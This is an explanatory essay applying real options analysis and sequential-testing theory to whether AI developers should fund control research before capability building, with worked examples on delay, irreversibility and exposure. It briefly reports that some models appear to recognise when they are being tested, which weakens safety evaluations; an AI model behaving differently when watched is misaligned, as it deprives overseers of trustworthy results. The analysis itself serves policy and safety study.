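# When Control Research Should Precede Capability Building: A Real Options Analysis

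## What it means to study control before building capability

Real options analysis is a branch of economics that puts a value on being able to postpone a costly, irreversible step whose outcome is uncertain. Economists developed it for business investments such as factories, but the reasoning also applies to the developer of a powerful technology, who must decide whether to build capability or study control first. Capability building makes the technology able to do more, and control research makes its harms preventable or containable. A capability-first program builds the more powerful system and then learns to control it, while a control-first program does the research before the next step in capability and so gets that capability later.

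In AI, control research is usually called safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the aim of this research as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It uses "control" more narrowly, to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary. Control research in the wider sense also includes the tests and design methods that come earlier.

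In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic made a small-scale choice of this sort when it delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first stage of training, on a large body of data) by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose US competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. Real options analysis is a way to weigh what a developer gives up by such a delay against what it gains.

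### Where the usual investment test goes wrong

The usual test of an investment is its net present value. The investor adds up the gains expected in each future year, marking down the later ones because money next year is worth less than money now, then subtracts the cost and invests if the result is positive. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out that this rule, as business schools usually teach it, is incorrect when the investment is irreversible and can be delayed.

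Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory passes the net present value test, with a value of $300. But a firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price has risen, holds an opportunity worth $386 today. The $86 difference is the value of flexibility. If the firm had to build today or never, it should build today, but it does better to wait because it can also build next year. Building now gives up the opportunity to wait, so Pindyck adds that opportunity's $386 value to the $800 cost of the factory. The total is $1,186, which is more than the $1,100 the factory is worth.

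The firm in this example holds a real option: the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly step later. The finance economist Stewart Myers introduced the term to the literature in *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), an article on how much debt firms should take on. Myers (1976), the working paper of the same title, defined real options as opportunities to buy real assets on possibly favorable terms and compared them to call options, which let their holder buy a share at a fixed price.

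For practical purposes, a step is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost too much to be practical. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way, but a definition that covers every loss doesn't help in deciding when to wait. Practical irreversibility also comes in degrees. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which its owner could sell only to another steel company, and for little once demand for steel has dropped. Publishing an AI model's weights is closer to fully irreversible, since Casper and Mindermann say that the risks then spread internationally and irreversibly. Training the same model and keeping it in-house is probably easier to reverse, as long as nobody steals it.

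In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein had already drawn on the same theory to propose that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Doing control research before building capability is one way to buy such an option.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can build a new technology now. With probability 0.8 it proves controllable and yields 100. With probability 0.2 it does not, and the result is an irreversible loss of 200. The units are arbitrary, and they count everybody's gains and losses, the developer's included. Building now is worth

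0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

This is more than zero, so the project passes the ordinary test.

Now let the developer wait one period and spend 5 on control research that settles whether the technology is controllable. If it is, the developer builds. If it isn't, the developer stops, and is out only the cost of the research. A benefit that arrives a period late counts for less, and a discount factor of 0.9 expresses this: 1 unit next period is worth 0.9 today. Waiting is worth

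0.9 × 80 − 5 = 67.

The developer therefore gains 27 by waiting. It avoids an expected loss of 40, gives up 8 because the benefit comes later, and spends 5 on the research. So a project can pass the ordinary test and still be worth delaying.

In Pindyck's factory the information costs nothing and is certain to arrive, since the widget price reveals itself after a year. Research is less obliging. Let it give an answer only with probability p. Without an answer the developer knows no more than before, and builds anyway for an expected 40, one period late. Waiting is then worth

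0.9 × [80p + 40(1 − p)] − 5 = 31 + 36p,

which beats building now only if p exceeds 0.25. The value drops quickly as the research gets less reliable. At p = 0.5 waiting gains 9, a third of what certain research gains, because the developer pays for the delay and the research in full whether or not an answer comes. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, a paper in decision analysis, warns of the same trap in general terms: a perfect intervention can have a high value while a somewhat imperfect one has a low value, and an analyst who calculates only the perfect case will give bad advice.

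When p = 0, waiting is worth 31. It is worth the same to a developer who would build regardless of the answer, even if the research produces one. Building now is worth 40, so waiting is a mistake for that developer.

The example is a staged investment, which the developer pays for in steps and can stop after each one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of when firms should adopt AI, repeats a caution from the management literature that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a bounded downside and a meaningful choice at that point. The last condition would be easy to fail. A company that has already promised the product to customers, or borrowed against the revenue from it, may have no real choice left by the time the research is finished. And if the research requires building a dangerous prototype, the downside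 is not limited to the 5 that the research costs.

### The four quantities that decide the matter

Whether control research should come first depends on the size of the irreversible loss, the cost of delay, the productivity of the research, and what rivals do. The example is simple enough to vary these factors one at a time.

Start with the loss. If the research is certain to succeed, waiting is worth 67 however large the loss would have been, because the developer never incurs it. Building now gets worse as the loss grows, and research needs less and less chance of success to be worth waiting for:

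| Irreversible loss | Value of building now | Chance of an answer at which waiting breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 20 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.07 |

Whether a developer gains by waiting depends on how much of the loss it bears. If it collects the whole benefit but would bear less than 65 of the total loss of 200, it does better by building now, even though everyone taken together would gain 27 from waiting. Pindyck's firm doesn't face this conflict because it risks its own money.

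The spread of outcomes matters as well as their average. If the benefit rises to 150 and the loss to 400, building now is still worth 40, but waiting for conclusive research is worth 103. Tewari proves a similar result for his adoption model, where more uncertainty around the same average never lowers the value of waiting and does not change the value of deploying immediately. His firms risk being stuck with an outdated system, which is much milder than a catastrophe, but the same logic applies because waiting lets the decision-maker keep the good outcomes and decline the bad ones.

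The discount factor represents the loss from delay. If the research is certain to succeed, waiting is better until one period's delay removes about 44 percent of the benefit. With p = 0.5, the limit is 25 percent. Pindyck names two sources of this loss, the income a firm forgoes and the risk that other firms enter the market. A technology with wide benefits has more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists medicine, science and poverty reduction among the things that AI could improve, and a patient who dies before a treatment arrives is also an irreversible loss. A fair calculation has to count such losses against waiting.

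Safety productivity is how much protection a given amount of control research provides. In the example, it is the p that the developer gets for its 5 units. If the same research cost 10 units, the developer would need a 39 percent chance of an answer instead of 25 percent. Productivity can also change as the technology develops. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how to pace AI, allows for stronger AI systems making safety research more productive, in which case learning first may not be best.

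The example so far assumes that the developer has no rivals and that the opportunity will still be there a period later. Pindyck's counterexample is a market with room for only one firm, where a competitor is about to enter. If a rival had a 37.5 percent chance of taking the whole benefit during the wait, there would be no advantage in waiting, even for research that was certain to succeed. This calculation leaves out the chance that the rival itself causes the 200 loss.

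### Revealing a danger and reducing it

The research in the example shows whether the technology is dangerous, without making it safer. In the one case in five where it is dangerous, the developer abandons it and gets nothing. Other research can make the danger less likely. Suppose that for the same 5 units and the same delay, researchers could find a method that makes the technology controllable in every case. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85, which is 18 more than the 67 from research that only reveals the danger, because the developer would no longer have to abandon the bad cases.

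Partial success is more realistic. If research halves the chance of disaster, from 0.2 to 0.1, without showing which case the developer is in, waiting is worth 58. Research would have to cut the chance to about 0.067 for waiting to be worth 67, as it is with a perfect test. But waiting is better than building now if research cuts the chance below 0.167, a fairly small improvement on 0.2.

Decision analysts call these two things the value of information and the value of control. *The Value of Information and Control*, from Poole and Mackworth's textbook of artificial intelligence, explains that the value of information is never negative, since a decision-maker can ignore it, and that an imperfect test is worth at most as much as perfect information. Information has no value if the best decision would be the same whatever the answer. A test is therefore worth nothing to a developer who will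 build no matter what, and waiting for it yields the 31 calculated above. Research that halves the risk still yields 58 to that developer, because it works without anybody changing their mind.

Control can also make decisions worse. In the textbook's fire-alarm example, an agent must decide whether to call the fire department, and smoke is a sign of fire. The agent's best policy has an expected value of −22.6. Knowing whether someone has tampered with the alarm improves it to −20.9, and controlling the tampering improves it to −20.7. But if the agent controls the smoke without being able to see the fire, the value drops to −23.2, below the original −22.6, because smoke is no longer evidence of fire. A safety method that removes the visible signs of a problem without fixing it would do the same kind of damage.

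Tests can also give wrong answers, which makes waiting less valuable. In the example, a test that misses half of the uncontrollable technologies cuts the value of waiting from 67 to 49. A test that raises a false alarm on half of the controllable ones cuts it from 67 to 31, because most of the technologies are controllable and the false alarms lead the developer to discard good ones. Missed dangers are a current concern for AI. Casper and Mindermann report that some models now show signs of recognizing when they are being tested, which reduces trust in the results.

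Their agenda mostly separates the two purposes. Risk assessment is meant to establish how severe and how likely a harm is, while design methods and later monitoring and intervention are meant to reduce it. In practice the purposes overlap, because monitoring a system both reveals trouble and gives its operators a chance to stop it.

How much weight to put on each depends on whether the 0.2 in the example is a fact to discover or a number that people can change. Amodei takes the second view of AI. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and safeguard their models, and he rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, an analysis that treats control research only as a test undervalues it. But he also expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use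 maliciously. To the extent that this holds, a developer who waits at today's level of capability will miss the part of the risk reduction that comes only from building.

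## Theory: when an irreversible decision should wait

A theory much like real options analysis arose separately in environmental economics, where the irreversible step is developing wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by criticizing studies of pollution damage for treating uncertain quantities as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Both found that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible act too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral and so cares only about the average outcome.

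### The error in planning with averages

Suppose that developing a tract of land next year will be worth either 10 or −10, with equal odds, and that leaving it alone is worth 0. A planner who expects to know which by then will develop only if it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 5 on average. If the planner instead considers only the average value of developing, which is 0, waiting appears to be worth nothing. Both planners assign the same value to developing today, because doing so leaves no later choice for information to improve.

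Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Let D and P be the future values of developing and preserving, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. Then

E[max(D, P)] ≥ max(E[D], E[P]).

The left side is what a planner gets by learning before choosing, and the right side is what the planner gets by choosing based on averages. The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality and holds for any probabilities. A planner who uses averages can therefore undervalue waiting but never overvalues it. Fisher admits that this mistake was common among "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author".

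### Quasi-option value

The gap between the two sides is the quasi-option value, the part of the value of waiting that comes from expected new information. According to Fisher, Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that it is a conditional value of information, meaning what the information is worth to someone who has not yet taken the irreversible step.

In the developer's example from the opening section, postponing with conclusive research is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 before the developer pays for the research. Postponing and learning nothing is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36. The quasi-option value is therefore

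72 − 36 = 36.

The developer keeps only part of this. Building now is worth 40, so the delay alone costs 4, and the research costs another 5, which leaves the gain of 27. If the research gives an answer only with probability p, the quasi-option value is 36p. Waiting breaks even when 36p equals 9, the combined cost of delay and research, which gives the earlier threshold of p = 0.25.

A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. If a period's delay halved the value of everything, the quasi-option value would still be 20, but the delay would lose 20 and the research would cost 5, so the developer should build now. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the corrected rule that a project should go ahead today only if its net present value exceeds the quasi-option value plus what he calls the simple option value, the value of being able to build later without having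 learned anything. In the original example, the two option values are 36 each, and their sum of 72 is well above the net present value of 40, even after subtracting 5 for research.

The literature uses "option value" for more than one quantity. The $86 that Pindyck calculated for his widget factory is already net of the cost of delay, so subtracting that cost from it would count the cost twice. The factory's quasi-option value is about $114, from which the cost of a year's delay, about $27, has yet to be subtracted. Fisher argued that the two concepts are equivalent, but Traeger shows that they differ, as they do in this example.

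### How far benefits must exceed costs

In these examples the uncertainty ends after one period. Usually information keeps arriving, and decision-makers need to know how good a project must look before they stop waiting. McDonald and Siegel solved this problem in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) for a project whose value drifts and fluctuates continuously, and Dixit and Pindyck made the solution the core of their 1994 textbook, *Investment Under Uncertainty*.

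Let V be the present value of the finished project and I the sunk cost of building it. V changes according to

dV = αV dt + σV dz,

where α is its expected growth rate, dt is a short interval of time, dz is a random shock that averages zero, and σ is the volatility, roughly the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V. Let r be the risk-free interest rate and μ the total return that investors require from owning such a project. The difference δ = μ − α is the payout rate. It is the part of the return that only the owner of a finished project receives, such as the rent from an apartment building, and so it measures the cost of delay.

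The best policy is to invest when V first reaches

V* = [β/(β − 1)] × I,

where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

β is always greater than 1 if delay has a cost, so the project must be worth more than it costs by a definite margin. With r and δ both at 4 percent and σ at 20 percent, the term r − δ drops out, the square root is 1.5, and β is 2. The investor should then wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Pindyck considers volatility of 20 to 30 percent conservative for many projects. At 40 percent, β falls to about 1.37 and the multiple rises to about 3.7.

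The formula gives these multiples for an interest rate of 4 percent:

| Volatility (σ) | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The cost of delay matters about as much as the uncertainty. As δ becomes very large, the multiple approaches 1 and the ordinary net present value test becomes correct. If δ were zero, nobody would ever invest, because they would lose nothing by waiting. Pindyck uses the same logic to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them, even though oil prices had fallen. The companies perceived the future price as more uncertain, which made the opportunity to drill more valuable and drilling itself less attractive.

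This table does not give the hurdle for a developer of a dangerous technology. V cannot fall below zero, so an investor can lose at most I, whereas the loss in the opening example is twice the benefit. The investor also observes changes in V for free, while a developer has to pay for much of what it learns about safety. For a developer, too, the hurdle probably rises with uncertainty that will clear up in time and falls as the losses from delay grow.

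### Why bad news is what counts

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980, a working paper published as an article in 1983) gives a rule for when to wait that is easier to apply. An investor should invest now if and only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. The rule leaves out good news because an investor who has already committed benefits from it anyway.

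The opening example fits this rule, since the expected mistake of 40 exceeds the combined cost of delay and research, which is 13. (Delay accounts for 8 of the 13, not the 4 given above, because the 4 subtracts the benefit of postponing the possible loss.) If the good outcome were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the quasi-option value would still be 36, since the research would prevent the same disaster. The larger payoff would affect the decision only by raising the cost of delay. The developer should then build at once, for 760, instead of waiting for 715.

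Bernanke concludes that new information can strengthen the case for waiting even if it makes a project look better on average, provided it also makes the bad outcomes worse. He notes that it can be right to start a project with a small positive net present value today while deferring one with a very large net present value.

The principle applies to a developer choosing between building now and waiting, but not to one who would otherwise abandon the technology. If the possible loss were 500, building now would be worth −20, so without research the developer would not build. Research would then be worth 72 before costs, all of it from the chance of good news. Safety research can therefore speed up a technology that a cautious developer would otherwise have abandoned.

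New evidence changes an estimate less when there is already a lot of evidence. Bernanke pictures an investor's beliefs as an urn of black and white marbles, in which the share of white marbles is the estimated chance of a favorable result. Each observation adds one marble. The fewer marbles the urn holds, the more a single observation moves the estimate, and the less the investor commits at any given estimate. By this reasoning, the case for waiting is strongest early, when a little research can still change minds. It is weak when nobody expects the uncertainty to resolve soon, however large the uncertainty is.

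### When expecting to learn is no reason to hold back

The results so far mostly concern all-or-nothing choices. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, studied first decisions that can vary by degree.

One of his examples concerns a planner who can pave some farmland for highways now and more later, but can never turn highway back into farmland. Leaving one more acre unpaved today gains nothing if the evidence later favors highways, because the planner then paves it anyway. If the evidence favors farms, the acre is worth having, and it is worth more the stronger the evidence. The acre's value is therefore a convex function of the planner's later beliefs, since it stays at zero and then rises as those beliefs shift toward farms. Better information pushes beliefs toward the extremes, which raises the average of a convex function. So a planner who expects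 better information should pave less now.

Epstein's condition generalizes this. Let x be the size of the first decision, and let J be the highest payoff the decision-maker can expect afterwards, given x and the probabilities then assigned to the possible states of the world. The prospect of better information raises the best x if the derivative of J with respect to x is convex in those probabilities, and lowers it if the derivative is concave. If the derivative is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the odds and the kind of information. Epstein found no general answer even in a simple model of saving, where spending today irreversibly reduces what is left for tomorrow.

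In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) show that the answer is usually ambiguous and is clear only for special payoff functions. They also question the classical models' treatment of irreversibility as an infinite cost of going back. If that cost instead rises smoothly with the distance, the effect can disappear. In their version of Arrow and Fisher's problem, in which a planner decides how much of a forest to cut, the answer depends on the third derivatives of the cost function, which few planners are likely to know.

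*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* presents analytical and numerical results suggesting that Epstein's condition applies to more problems than earlier work indicated, and that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognize. The effect holds, for instance, if information is worth more to a decision-maker who has kept more flexibility. But the paper also finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

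An AI developer faces both kinds of decision. Publishing a model's weights is close to all-or-nothing, so the classical argument for waiting applies almost directly. Customer access and model autonomy are matters of degree, and the developer can usually reverse part of an increase in either at some cost. For these decisions, expecting better safety research is not automatically a reason to allow less of either today.

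Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that whether the prospect of better science should lead a society to consume less of a suspect good today depends on people's attitudes toward risk. They considered harms that build up with use, such as those of greenhouse gases or asbestos, and compared two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects to learn more about it. Better information will let that society match later consumption to the danger. This makes it richer on average, so it has less reason to cut back now. But it will also expose itself more when the news is good, which makes its future more variable as seen from today. People who like to build up a reserve against uncertainty will respond by cutting back early.

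Which effect is larger depends on two properties of the utility function v, which measures how much people value each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike gambles. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much an uncertain future makes them save. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, the prospect of better information makes more precaution today optimal if and only if P is at least 2A.

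With the utility functions that economists use most often, this means that relative risk aversion, which is A times consumption, must be below 1. Someone whose relative risk aversion is exactly 1 would be indifferent to a bet with even odds of doubling or halving their consumption. Oddly, then, only a society willing to take such a bet should become more careful when it expects science to progress. Gollier and colleagues report empirical estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, so it is unclear whether the condition holds in practice.

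In their simulations, the effect of better information on early consumption depends heavily on relative risk aversion. At a relative risk aversion of 0.5, going from no information to the best information they considered cuts early consumption from 10 to 4. If past use is also irreversible, early consumption falls below 2. At a relative risk aversion of 2, better information raises early consumption when use is reversible and has no consistent effect when it is irreversible.

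Precaution can still be right for a more risk-averse society. The model compares two levels of expected learning, and a danger can be bad enough to justify restraint at both. But the model undermines one inference in the argument for control-first development, that we should do less now because we will know more later.

### When waiting also locks something in

Arrow, Fisher and Henry assumed that only one of the two acts is irreversible. As Gollier and colleagues recount, Kolstad (1996) pointed out that pollution control can be irreversible too, because a society that buys the equipment can't quickly get rid of the equipment if it then learns that the damage is small. In his model, this is enough to make early precaution the wrong policy. In a 2000 paper on the timing of environmental policy, Pindyck weighed the sunk cost of a policy, which is a reason to postpone it, against the permanent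 damage that occurs in the meantime. The OECD also notes in a chapter on quasi-option value that benefits and policy costs may both be irreversible.

A developer that studies control first will probably lose more from the delay than it spends on research, and it can recover neither. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, distinguishes delays that gradually reduce the benefits from delays that miss a window of opportunity. The discount factor in the opening example covers only the gradual kind, because it assumes that every benefit still arrives, only later.

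Deaths during the delay are permanent losses. If AI would have produced a cure a year earlier, the people who die in that year never receive it. In the opening example, the developer should build now if waiting causes a permanent loss of more than 27 on top of the costs already counted. If the loss has only a one in ten chance of occurring, it would have to exceed 270, which is more than the 200 at stake in building. Deaths from diseases that AI might cure are closer to a certain loss, because some will occur in any year of delay. It is much less certain how many of them AI would prevent, and how soon.

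The risk of losing a lead may be another reason not to wait. McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper gives the example of an innovator whose project loses all its value because somebody else launches a better or cheaper product first. In their model, this risk works like a higher interest rate. With the 4 percent rates and 20 percent volatility used above, a 10 percent chance per year of losing everything to a rival lowers the investment multiple from 2 to about 1.5. The multiple approaches 1 as the risk grows but never falls below it, so the threat of a rival can remove the benefit of waiting but can't justify investing in a project that is worth less than it costs.

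This calculation covers only the firm's interests. When a rival launches first, the firm's project may be worthless, but the public still gets a product. The public loses whatever the slower developer would have done better, which might be a great deal if the rival is careless and very little if it isn't. A developer that treats its own lost lead as a loss to everyone is assuming that the rival is careless.

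All these models also assume that information arrives during the wait. If only the irreversible step yields the information, the case for waiting can disappear, as Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* with the release of genetically modified organisms.

### The same argument applied to regulation

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) argues that the case for waiting before an irreversible step also applies to governments considering AI regulation. Rinehart writes that regulators hold a real option because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. A new rule uses up some of that flexibility, so its benefits should exceed its costs by at least the value of the flexibility lost. He adds that waiting would not leave AI ungoverned in the United States, where he counts more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other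 documents, in addition to consumer protection law and product recall powers. He mainly criticizes hurried legislation by individual states.

The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the rule is the step that is hard to reverse. Sunstein used the same theory to recommend early spending against harms, because he saw the harm as irreversible. Which view is right depends on the particular rule and harm.

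Suppose that a rule costs 10 a year, and that it is equally likely to be useless or to prevent harm worth 30 a year. A year from now everyone will know which. Adopting the rule today gains 5 on average in the first year, 15 in prevented harm less the cost of 10. If the legislature can repeal a useless rule after that year, it should adopt the rule now. But if the rule would stay on the books for twenty years regardless, there is an even chance of wasting 10 a year for another nineteen years, an expected loss of 95, and Rinehart's advice to wait is correct. Finally, let the harm be permanent as well, so that one year without the rule costs 30 in each of the twenty years. The first year of protection is then worth 290 on average after its cost, and the legislature should act now even though it may be stuck with a useless rule. (For simplicity these figures leave out discounting.)

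Rules vary in how easily they can be reversed. A legislature can repeal a reporting requirement fairly easily, though companies do not recover what they spent on complying. A licensing system that creates an agency and protects existing firms would be harder to dismantle. The harms that rules are meant to prevent also vary in this way. Courts can partly compensate people harmed by a discriminatory hiring tool, but dangerous model weights cannot be recalled once they are released.

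Waiting is also valuable to regulators only if they learn in the meantime. The OECD treats the opportunity to gather information as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Rinehart holds that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". If so, his argument is weakest against rules that require companies to test their systems and report the results, because those rules supply the information regulators would be waiting for.

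## Theory: which of two research tasks to do first

A developer that plans to do both control research and capability building must choose which to fund first. Suppose its product has value only if both tasks succeed, and the developer drops the project as soon as one fails. The order then doesn't change the chance of success, but it affects how much the developer spends if the project fails.

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to scheduling and logistics, call this a sequential testing problem. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) credits its solution to Mitten and Boothroyd, who each published it in 1960, and to Kadane, who published it in 1969. The three worked independently, on different applications.

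### The rule and two cases

Let task 1 cost c₁, succeed with probability p₁ and fail with probability q₁ = 1 − p₁, and likewise for task 2. A developer that starts with task 1 always pays c₁ but pays c₂ only if task 1 succeeds, so it expects to spend c₁ + p₁c₂. In the other order it expects to spend c₂ + p₂c₁. Starting with task 1 is cheaper if

q₁/c₁ > q₂/c₂.

The developer should therefore start with the task that has the higher probability of failure per unit of cost. The same rule applies to longer lists of tasks. If a list breaks the rule, some task comes directly before another with a higher ratio, and swapping the two lowers the expected cost.

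Suppose that control research costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.4, while capability building costs 100 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Control research should go first because its failure probability per unit of cost is 0.06, compared with 0.002 for capability building. Doing control research first costs 50 on average (10 + 0.4 × 100), while doing capability building first costs 108 (100 + 0.8 × 10).

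This result holds even if the probabilities are only rough estimates. Control research costs a tenth as much as capability building in this example, so doing it first is cheaper unless capability building is more than ten times as likely to fail. If capability building has a one in five chance of failing, it should go first only if control research has more than a 98 percent chance of succeeding.

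Now suppose both tasks cost 10, and control research has a 0.9 probability of success and capability building has 0.3. The expected cost is 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13 if capability building goes first and 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 if control research does. Starting with capability building is better here because it will probably fail, and control research would then be unnecessary.

A developer may also have several methods of control to try, any one of which would be enough. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of two decades of this research, gives the opposite rule for such cases, which is to start with the method that has the highest probability of success per unit of cost. If one method costs 4 units and works with probability 0.2, and another costs 6 units and works with probability 0.25, the developer should try the 4-unit method first, because 0.2/4 is greater than 0.25/6. So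 a developer can be right to put its control program first because the program will probably fail, while still using probability of success per unit of cost to choose which method to try first within it.

### The cost of having capability without control

These totals leave out the harm a capability could do before anyone can control it. Suppose both tasks cost 10, and having the capability while control research is still under way carries a 0.1 chance of losing 1,000. (A hazard rate of about 2 percent a year would produce that chance over five years.) Capability building succeeds with probability 0.3, so capability-first now carries an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 30. Its total rises from 13 to 43, while control-first still costs 19 and is now the cheaper order.

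More generally, let L be the expected loss from this exposure, which is 100 in the example. Control-first is cheaper if

q(control) × c(capability) + p(capability) × L > q(capability) × c(control).

With the numbers above, this holds once L exceeds 20. A 2 percent chance of losing 1,000 is enough to reverse the order, even though control research is very likely to succeed and capability building is not. The exposure term also grows with the probability that capability building works, so a developer confident in its capability work has more reason to study control first than one with doubts.

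| Costs and chances of success | Control-first | Capability-first | Capability-first with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 10 at 0.4, capability 100 at 0.8 | 50 | 108 | 188 |
| Control 10 at 0.9, capability 10 at 0.3 | 19 | 13 | 43 |

Models of ordinary research omit this term. In the formula that Agnetis and colleagues use, the expected cost includes only the cost of each test multiplied by the probability of having to perform it. Their examples are machine parts, medical examinations and new products that need to pass safety tests before launch. Omitting the term is reasonable for a drug, because a compound that works but has not passed its toxicology tests can be stored without harming anyone. It is much less reasonable for an AI model that someone could steal, or that its developer already uses internally.

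The exposure can also continue after the research ends, if control research fails and the developer cannot get rid of the capability. When control research succeeds with probability 0.4 and capability building with probability 0.8, capability-first leads to this outcome 48 percent of the time. Control-first avoids it entirely, provided that the developer actually stops when control research fails.

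### Paying for a stage that will probably fail

The sequencing rule assumes that the project is worth doing, which can depend on the right to stop. In the case with cheap control research, both tasks succeed 32 percent of the time, so a payoff of 200 is worth 64 on average. A developer committed to paying for both tasks would spend 110 and lose 46 on average. A developer that studies control first, and stops if that research fails, would spend 50 and gain 14 on average. The project would fail the ordinary expected-value test, and it would also fail if evaluated at the capability-first cost of 108.

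Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out how far this argument goes. In their model of staged investment, a developer learns more about the benefit at each stage but receives it only at the end. Let μ be the expected benefit, σ its standard deviation (a measure of how uncertain it is), and C the expected cost of finishing. If Y is a normally distributed variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the developer should continue if

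E[Y | Y ≥ μ] ≥ C,

where the left side is the average of Y over the cases in which it is at least μ. For a remaining cost of 100, the formula gives these cutoffs:

| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

The last row means it can be right to spend money on a project whose expected benefit is negative even before subtracting the cost of finishing it. The developer pays for the chance that the next stages will show the project is worth finishing. If they don't, it would quit rather than accept a negative benefit.

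These cutoffs assume that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. Some early stages reduce it faster. Roberts and Weitzman's example is wind-tunnel testing of small aircraft models, which settles many questions for a small part of the budget. A developer with such a stage ahead of it should accept even weaker prospects. If it can choose the order of the stages, it should begin with those that remove the most variance per unit of cost. For pass-or-fail tasks, this is close to the sequencing rule, but with the odds of failure in place of the probability. Before exposure is counted, the two rules give the same order in both cases above.

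A cheap, uncertain control stage fits this description well, but only if the developer treats it as compulsory. Roberts and Weitzman also studied optional stages, such as a seismic test before drilling for oil, which a company can skip and drill anyway. Here there are two cutoffs, one as far above zero as the other is below. The company pays for more tests only while the expected benefit lies between them. Below the range it gives up, and above it the company goes straight to drilling. A developer free to skip control research would therefore skip it when the capability looks most profitable. (Weitzman and two colleagues applied the main model to synthetic fuel plants in the same year.)

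### Whether to postpone the control research itself

Control research has sunk costs, as do other irreversible steps. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, a working paper published as an article in 1993, shows that whether sunk costs justify waiting depends on the source of the uncertainty. He calls the uncertainty technical when the amount of work a project will take can only be learned by doing it. Waiting then has no value, because no information arrives in the meantime.

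In his example, a first phase costs $1 and has an even chance of finishing the project. Otherwise the firm needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80 and its expected cost is $3, so the usual test rejects it. But a firm that pays for the first phase and quits if it would need the second can expect −1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = $0.40. In the general model, when the interest rate is zero, the firm should start as long as the expected cost is below

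(1 + β²/2) × V,

where V is the value of the finished project and β measures the technical uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the total cost is half its expected value, the limit is 1.2 times V. If the two are equal, it is 1.5 times V.

Costs can also change for reasons outside the project, such as wages or regulation. This uncertainty favors waiting, just as the uncertain widget price did in the factory example. In his numerical results, outside uncertainty matters far more than technical uncertainty for most large investments, but he expects technical uncertainty to dominate in some research programs.

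So if a developer is unsure how hard control will be, and only its own research can resolve this, it should start that research at once. In that case, the theory of irreversible decisions supports delaying the capability while the research goes on, but not delaying the research itself. Postponing the research makes more sense if other laboratories are about to publish methods the developer could use.

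Technical uncertainty also applies to capability building. A firm learns how hard a capability is to build only by building it, so Pindyck's reasoning would support an early start there too. But in his model, a firm that quits loses only what it has spent. Once a capability can cause a large loss by existing, quitting no longer limits the loss to that amount.

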